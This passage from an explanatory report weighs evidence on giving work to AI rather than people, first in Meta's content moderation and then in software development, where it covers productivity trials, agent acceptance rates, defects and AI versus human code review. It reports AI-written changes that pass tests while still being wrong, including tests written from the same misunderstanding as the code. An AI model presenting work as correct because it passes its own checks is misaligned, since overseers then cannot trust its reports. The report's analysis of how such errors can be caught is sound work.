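This plan assigns work by the type of item and how serious a mistake would be. Meta supported it with results from early tests. The AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. A system for detecting fake sites reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

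These are company claims about different things. The 7% reduction is an outcome for users. Catching twice as many violations may partly reflect how many posts the AI can examine. If an AI examined ten times as many posts as a team of reviewers and caught twice as many violations, it could still have missed a larger share of the violations in its posts than the reviewers missed in theirs.

According to heise online's summary of a June 2026 Financial Times report, language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and the company wanted AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI and that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denied this and said the aim was better quality.

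No published accounts support the savings figure. By a rough calculation, Facebook's 15,000 reviewers in 2023 would have cost $1.2 billion if each worked 2,000 hours a year at $40 an hour, and many contractors' staff earn far less than $40 an hour. Savings of several billion dollars would therefore have to include savings elsewhere, such as in work on Instagram and advertisements.

Some employees told the newspaper that Meta was moving too fast. They said the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked good enough measures of their performance, which the company disputes. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* explains that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. These include decisions on appeals, according to heise online. Appeals can teach a model about wrongful removals but very little about harmful posts that stayed up. The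 models will also have fewer new human decisions to learn from as AI takes over more reviews.

### What Meta's comparison leaves out

Meta's main evidence is that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. If these figures are accurate, the AI is better at moderation than people are.

Removing people may still not be the best policy. As in the 1,000-item example, the averages don't show how many of the AI's mistakes people would have got right. To find out, Meta would need people and the AI to judge the same random sample of posts independently.

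An average can also hide where the AI does worse. Suppose people's mistakes were spread evenly across languages. An AI that made 20% fewer mistakes than people on the four-fifths of posts in languages it handled well, and 15% more on the rest, would still make 13% fewer overall. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but those figures don't show how accurate the systems are in each language.

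In late November 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarised a Guardian report in which Meta staff said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. They also said that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. If an organisation automates reviews and cuts the staff who handle exceptions at the same time, either change could cause a rise in uncorrected mistakes.

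Meta replied with the same figures, 13% and 10%, which it said came from its latest tests, and said that users can appeal. By June it had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. A comparison between one model and human reviewers may not hold for the model that replaces it, so Meta should report which model it tested.

Outside evidence suggests problems but does not measure how common they are. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times the earlier monthly rate, but the group may have received more reports, and some of the takedowns may have been correct. In October, IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*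 (2026) described a series of failures involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil. Neither source shows whether people would have made fewer mistakes on the same accounts.

Aswad and colleagues accept that the new systems could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in less widely used languages. They urge Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. They also call for regular audits of actual performance. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research that will produce guidance for the whole industry.

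Protecting human moderators is a reason to automate, apart from any gain in accuracy. A commentator quoted by Heer points out that looking at violent and abusive material can do moderators lasting harm. In the cost rule given earlier, this harm is part of the cost of a review, and it could justify leaving some graphic posts to an AI that is slightly less accurate than a person.

### Meta's own error rate

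Meta publishes one figure for its mistakes. In the third quarter of 2025, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram. If the total was 200 billion, that could mean up to 200 million wrongful removals.

The percentage looks small because it is a share of all content, most of which nobody would consider removing. If Meta removed 1% of all content, an error rate of 0.1% would mean that one removal in ten was wrong. If it removed 0.3%, one in three would be wrong. The figure also leaves out violations that Meta failed to remove, and it combines errors made by people and AI, so it can't show which of them should decide.

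Meta's figures on scams have a similar gap. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but these figures don't show how many it missed.

Future figures may be harder to interpret, because Meta plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. Suppose the moderating AI leaves up 100 posts because it doesn't recognise their coded language. If the measuring AI has the same weakness and recognises only 20 of them, Meta's estimate will leave out the other 80. Meta would find these shared errors if trained people labelled a random sample of posts without seeing either AI's answers.

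## Evidence from software development

Radiologists and moderators mostly choose from a short list of answers, but developers write code, and there are usually many acceptable ways to write it. Two people who fix the same bug may write different code that works equally well, so a reviewer can't check their work against a single correct answer. A developer can also repair a flawed change instead of rejecting it. A person often has to read the code to judge it, which takes longer than choosing between two answers.

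Software does have one easy check. Developers write tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare the result with what it should be. Coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files and run programs, use these tests to correct their own work. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared chatbots that only wrote code with agents that also ran and revised it. On 40 statistical programming tasks, working as an agent raised the success rate of two recent models from 79% to 97%. It removed almost all the loud failures, in which the code stops or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the code runs and gives a wrong value. Most of the remaining failures were silent, so someone still had to check the code.

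### When delegation saves writing time but loses overall

The cost rule given earlier compares the two parties' chances of error with the cost of a review. For work that an AI writes, the rule also has to include the time people spend explaining, checking and repairing. With everything measured in minutes, a developer should hand a change to an AI if

w > s + r + q × f + (a − h) × D

Here w is the time the developer would take to write the change, s is the time to explain it to the AI, and r is the extra time spent checking the AI's version. The AI's version needs repair with probability q, and repairing it takes time f. A defect survives in the finished code with probability a if the AI wrote the code and h if the developer did, and D is the time later lost to a surviving defect.

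In this invented example, 40% of the AI's changes need a 50-minute repair. A defect survives in 6% of the AI's changes and 3% of the developer's, and each surviving defect takes eight hours to deal with.

| Minutes per change | Developer writes | AI writes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or explaining | 60 | 10 |
| Extra checking | 0 | 20 |
| Expected repair | 0 | 20 |
| Expected cost of surviving defects | 14 | 29 |
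| Total | 74 | 79 |

Delegation saves 50 minutes of writing but takes about five minutes longer overall. A firm that stopped counting when the code went into use would count 50 minutes with the AI and 60 without it, and conclude that the AI had saved time. If only 20% of the AI's changes needed repair, delegation would be about five minutes faster overall.

### What the productivity experiments measured

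*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three field experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave a random subset of their developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. The companies designed and ran the experiments, according to MIT Sloan. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be between 6% and 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

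*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a trial of 16 experienced developers working on projects they had known for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. One possible reason, based on the allocation rule, is that someone who knows a project well can write a change quickly, but still has to explain the task to the AI and check what it produces.

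The researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The tools they tested are now far out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the others. Both estimates are compatible with AI making no difference to the time taken.

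METR considers the new figures very weak evidence and thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

These trials measure the effect of access to a tool, not of allocation, because nobody assigned some tasks to an AI and others to people and then compared the results. METR came closest by randomising individual tasks, but developers who could use AI still decided how much of the work to give it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) also notes that randomised field experiments compare having AI with not having it. Developers held some tasks back from METR's trial, which suggests that allocation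 matters, because they evidently expected AI to help much more with some tasks than with others.

Newer studies cover agents that can carry out a whole task. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines Microsoft's introduction of two such agents in early 2026. According to a summary by Larridin, it found a 24% rise in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into a project. This is also evidence about the effect of having access to the agents, and a merged change isn't necessarily valuable.

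People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures, including the gap between perceived and actual speed in its first trial.

Faster coding may also do little for a firm if people can't keep up with the remaining work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI's large effect on coding shrinks by the time software is released. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that neither replaces the other well. In a standard economic model with that elasticity, where the two start out equally important and human effort stays the same, doubling the AI's contribution would raise output by about 21%, and no amount of extra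 AI work could raise it by more than 26%. The study also found moderately more new apps in four large marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

### Which changes developers hand over

Pull requests come closer to showing how developers divide the work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ones people wrote. Both were mainly bug fixes and new features. The agent's pull requests more often reorganised existing code, updated documentation or improved tests, while people's more often did project-specific maintenance, such as updating the outside software a project relies on. Projects accepted 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of people's.

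*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) breaks down agents' acceptance rates by task.

| Task | Agents' pull requests accepted |
|---|---|
| Routine chores | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

To decide from this table which tasks an AI should get, a router would also need people's acceptance rates for the same tasks. If projects accepted only 50% of people's performance improvements, agents would have the advantage on those tasks despite their low acceptance rate. Developers also choose what to give an agent, so the table probably covers tasks they expected it to do well.

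Acceptance also depends on who is deciding. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some of that difference may reflect better fixes, but some projects don't take code from agents. The measured rate also depends on the choice of data and definitions. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* puts the acceptance rate for GitHub Copilot's pull requests at 68%, while *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) puts it at 45%.

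Rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that manually examined agents' rejected pull requests. Most failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they didn't build or pass tests.

### What passing the tests leaves out

Researchers usually score coding agents with automated tests, but the maintainers responsible for a project's code apply a broader standard. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three well-known projects to review 296 changes written by AI models released between 2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

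They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so even good code can fail a review if the reviewer's taste differs. After allowing for this, METR found that about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The overall acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Tests rarely catch poor style, but it makes the code harder to change later. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on AI, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review. Newer models may also do better.

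Tests can also miss wrong behaviour. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that 18.6% of 14,446 changes written by 39 agents passed SWE-bench Verified's tests but failed a stricter set. Stricter tests aren't always right, though. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This is the problem of faulty labels again, and it can make an AI look better or worse than it is.

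### Defects in human and AI code

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) made the largest direct comparison of human and AI code. They took 787,562 functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) from public projects and had AI models write new versions from each function's description. They ran automatic checkers on the originals and the AI versions. The table shows the share of functions with at least one warning. The AI columns give the range across three models.

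| Language | Defect warnings, human | Defect warnings, AI | Security warnings, human | Security warnings, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 55% | 39–62% | 5.6% | 5.7–8.0% |
| Java | 34% | 27–70% | 3.0% | 6.1–19.6% |
| C | 46% | 42–49% | 8.9% | 6.7–9.4% |

The difference between models is often larger than the difference between AI and people. The AI versions were about half as long, partly because they seemed to leave out error handling and unusual cases. A checker has fewer places to find faults in shorter code, so the security gap in Python and Java is wider per line than per function.

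The types of warning differ more clearly. People's code had problems typical of large, old projects, such as complicated logic in Java and direct use of another component's internal parts in Python. The AI models often declared inputs they never used. In Python, OpenAI's model wrote code that might let an attacker run commands about six times as often as people did (13,419 warnings against 2,243). People's code had far more warnings about failing to check for unusual conditions (13,157 against 1,539). In C, people's code had more of the most serious warnings, which mainly concern how a program handles memory.

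Differences in errors like this one make a second party useful, but a warning is not necessarily a bug, and the models are old. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, on 600 tasks that had produced many warnings before. About two-thirds of its answers had defect warnings and a third had security warnings. The researchers chose these tasks for their difficulty, so the rates are weak evidence about the model's ordinary work.

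By contrast, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined code from real projects and found possible security weaknesses in a smaller share of agents' pull requests (2.9%) than people's (4.6%). In particular, agents left passwords and other credentials in the code less often. Developers had picked the agents' tasks, and the agents could see the whole project, whereas the models in the function study worked from a short description.

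Kraishan also counted how often projects reversed a change within 90 days of merging it.

| Author | Changes reversed |
|---|---|
| People | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed reliably from people. The data ends in July 2025, and developers may have given the agents different kinds of work, so the ranking doesn't show which product is best today.

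Most problems that AI introduces are "code smells", which make code harder to understand or change without necessarily making it fail. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found that 9.1% of 302,579 AI-written commits (saved sets of changes) introduced at least one problem that its checkers could detect. Of those problems, 89.3% were code smells.

Two studies followed code for longer and reached different results on how much repair it needs. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked 182 projects for just over a year. Developers and agents changed AI-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but corrected the AI-written lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. People made more than half of the fixes to AI-written lines.

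Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how far such results depend on the method. They analysed 854,139 lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line when it moves and whether to compare code only within the same project. Code from agents that a developer supervised, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, whether the code outlasted human code depended on the method. When the researchers repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result about corrections depended on how they identified bug fixes. Code can last because nobody uses it, so survival is only a rough sign of quality.

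This evidence leaves the sign of a − h in the allocation rule uncertain. A firm would do better to measure the difference for its own agents and code than to assume that AI-written code has more surviving defects.

### What human and AI reviewers catch

Before a project merges a code change, a person or an AI may review it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. AI reviewers proposed improvements or pointed out defects in over 95% of their comments. Human reviewers did this too, but 31% of their comments on other people's code were questions about what the code was for or why the author had written it that way. They also explained the project's conventions and asked for tests.

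Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers, but AI reviewers made over three times as many. If those rates apply to all the suggestions, developers adopted about 14,500 from people and 14,600 from AI, and rejected or ignored about 73,000 more from AI, which they may still have had to read. The AI suggestions they adopted also tended to make the code longer and more complex than the adopted human suggestions did.

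People and AI together seem to find more problems in code than either finds alone. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed, and it raised about 2.4 times as many possible problems as they had. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of review complement each other and recommended adding an AI review after the human one.

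*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied the instruction files that tell agents how to work on a project. In 78% of cases where people and AI reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. AI reviewers concentrated on formatting and broken references, while people noticed what was missing, untrue or out of date. In a separate test, three AI reviewers reproduced only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns people had raised. However, people may be better at judging written instructions like these than program code.

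Both studies compare comments, but an extra comment doesn't always identify another defect. Tests with known defects give a better idea of what each kind of reviewer misses. An older study of Mozilla, cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), found that 54% of human reviews missed bugs in changes that the project then approved.

Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes an AI review tool, tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that had passed the original tests, 55 of which they classed as wrong. The largest model accepted 45% of the wrong changes at the highest effort setting tested, compared with 67% at the lowest. The two smaller models accepted 49% and 51% at the same highest setting. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour checked by the test they failed, so accepting some of them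 may have been reasonable.

An imperfect AI review can still be worthwhile because it is cheap. The largest model's reviews cost about nine cents each on average. Suppose 1,000 changes pass their tests and 186 of them are wrong, the proportion that Shen and colleagues found. A reviewer that catches 55% of the wrong changes would flag 102 and miss 84. Across all models and settings, the AI also rejected about 9% of correct changes. At that rate, the reviewer would also flag 70 correct changes. A person would then have to examine 172 flagged changes, 59% of them wrong.

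### When one model writes and reviews

The calculation for 1,000 changes assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch any wrong change, which may not be true if the same model wrote the code. Two reviewers that each miss 45% of defects would together miss about 20% if their misses were independent, but 45% if they missed the same defects. As discussed earlier, even different language models share many errors.

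*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the problem is worst when the reviewer has no separate statement of what the code should do. Suppose a shop wants to give free delivery on orders over $100, and the AI writes code that also gives it on orders of exactly $100. If the AI writes the tests from the same misunderstanding, they will pass. A reviewer that sees only the code and the tests will find that they agree, and cannot see the mistake without knowing what the shop wanted.

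In public projects, agents rarely review AI-written code, and when they do, they usually review their own. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed AI-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent had written it.

Having a different model do the second review may help catch more errors, though the evidence is limited. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work and had several models review the work. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. When the same model did both reviews, 52% of the errors found were caught by both, compared with 37% to 46% when different models did them.

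This doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 helped because it was different, since it may simply have been a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and on those the original model did better than the others when it reviewed the work in a new session. A weaker model from another company was no improvement, so a firm should choose a second reviewer for its ability as well as its independence.

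Models' favouritism towards their own output is probably a smaller problem than shared blind spots. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews studies that found this favouritism in some models, but the effect was small and uneven. In one study, when quality was equal, eight of 20 models favoured their own work and nine favoured other models' work.

### The value of human review as agents improve

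Coding agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes delegation much more attractive, even if checking takes longer. Suppose a developer would need 480 minutes for a task. Explaining it to an agent takes 20 minutes, checking takes 90, and there is a 40% chance of a two-hour repair. If extra defects that survive checking add another 50 minutes on average, delegation takes an average of 208 minutes and saves 272.

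Human attention then becomes the limit. If each check takes 90 minutes, one person can check about five such changes in an eight-hour day, while agents can produce far more. Shen and colleagues cite data on more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Zhong and colleagues found that people exchanged about 12% more comments when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code.

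Many projects seem to skip human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human review for 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, although people may have read some of them without commenting. Xia and Miller found that AI-written code needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more changes without review. This relative maintenance was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of unreviewed changes. Projects that review less may also differ in other ways, so this doesn't establish that more review would have prevented the extra work.

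Whether a person should read a change depends on how often reading finds something important. In the 60-minute example, checking takes 20 minutes. Repairing a harmful defect found at that stage takes 50 minutes but avoids a loss of 480 minutes, so it saves 430. Checking therefore saves time overall if it finds a harmful defect in more than about one change in 21. If reviewers notice only half of such defects, roughly in line with the Mozilla figure, more than about one change in 11 must contain one for checking to save time.

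A better agent can bring the rate below that for routine changes, and an AI reviewer can lower it further by catching some defects first. Having a person read every change would then take more time than it saved. But if a surviving defect would cause 100 hours of work, as it might in a payment system, reading every change is worthwhile even when only one in 150 has a harmful defect. As agents improve, people should spend less time on routine changes and more on code where mistakes are serious or tests are weak.

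People may also do more good by reviewing the instructions before the agent starts. A person who reads the shop's request and writes one test for an order of exactly $100 would prevent the delivery error without reading any of the agent's code. This work suits people because they already notice problems such as missing requirements and unclear purposes more often than AI reviewers do. Reviewing the instructions wouldn't catch a security weakness that nobody thought to test for, so a firm would still need someone to read the riskiest code.
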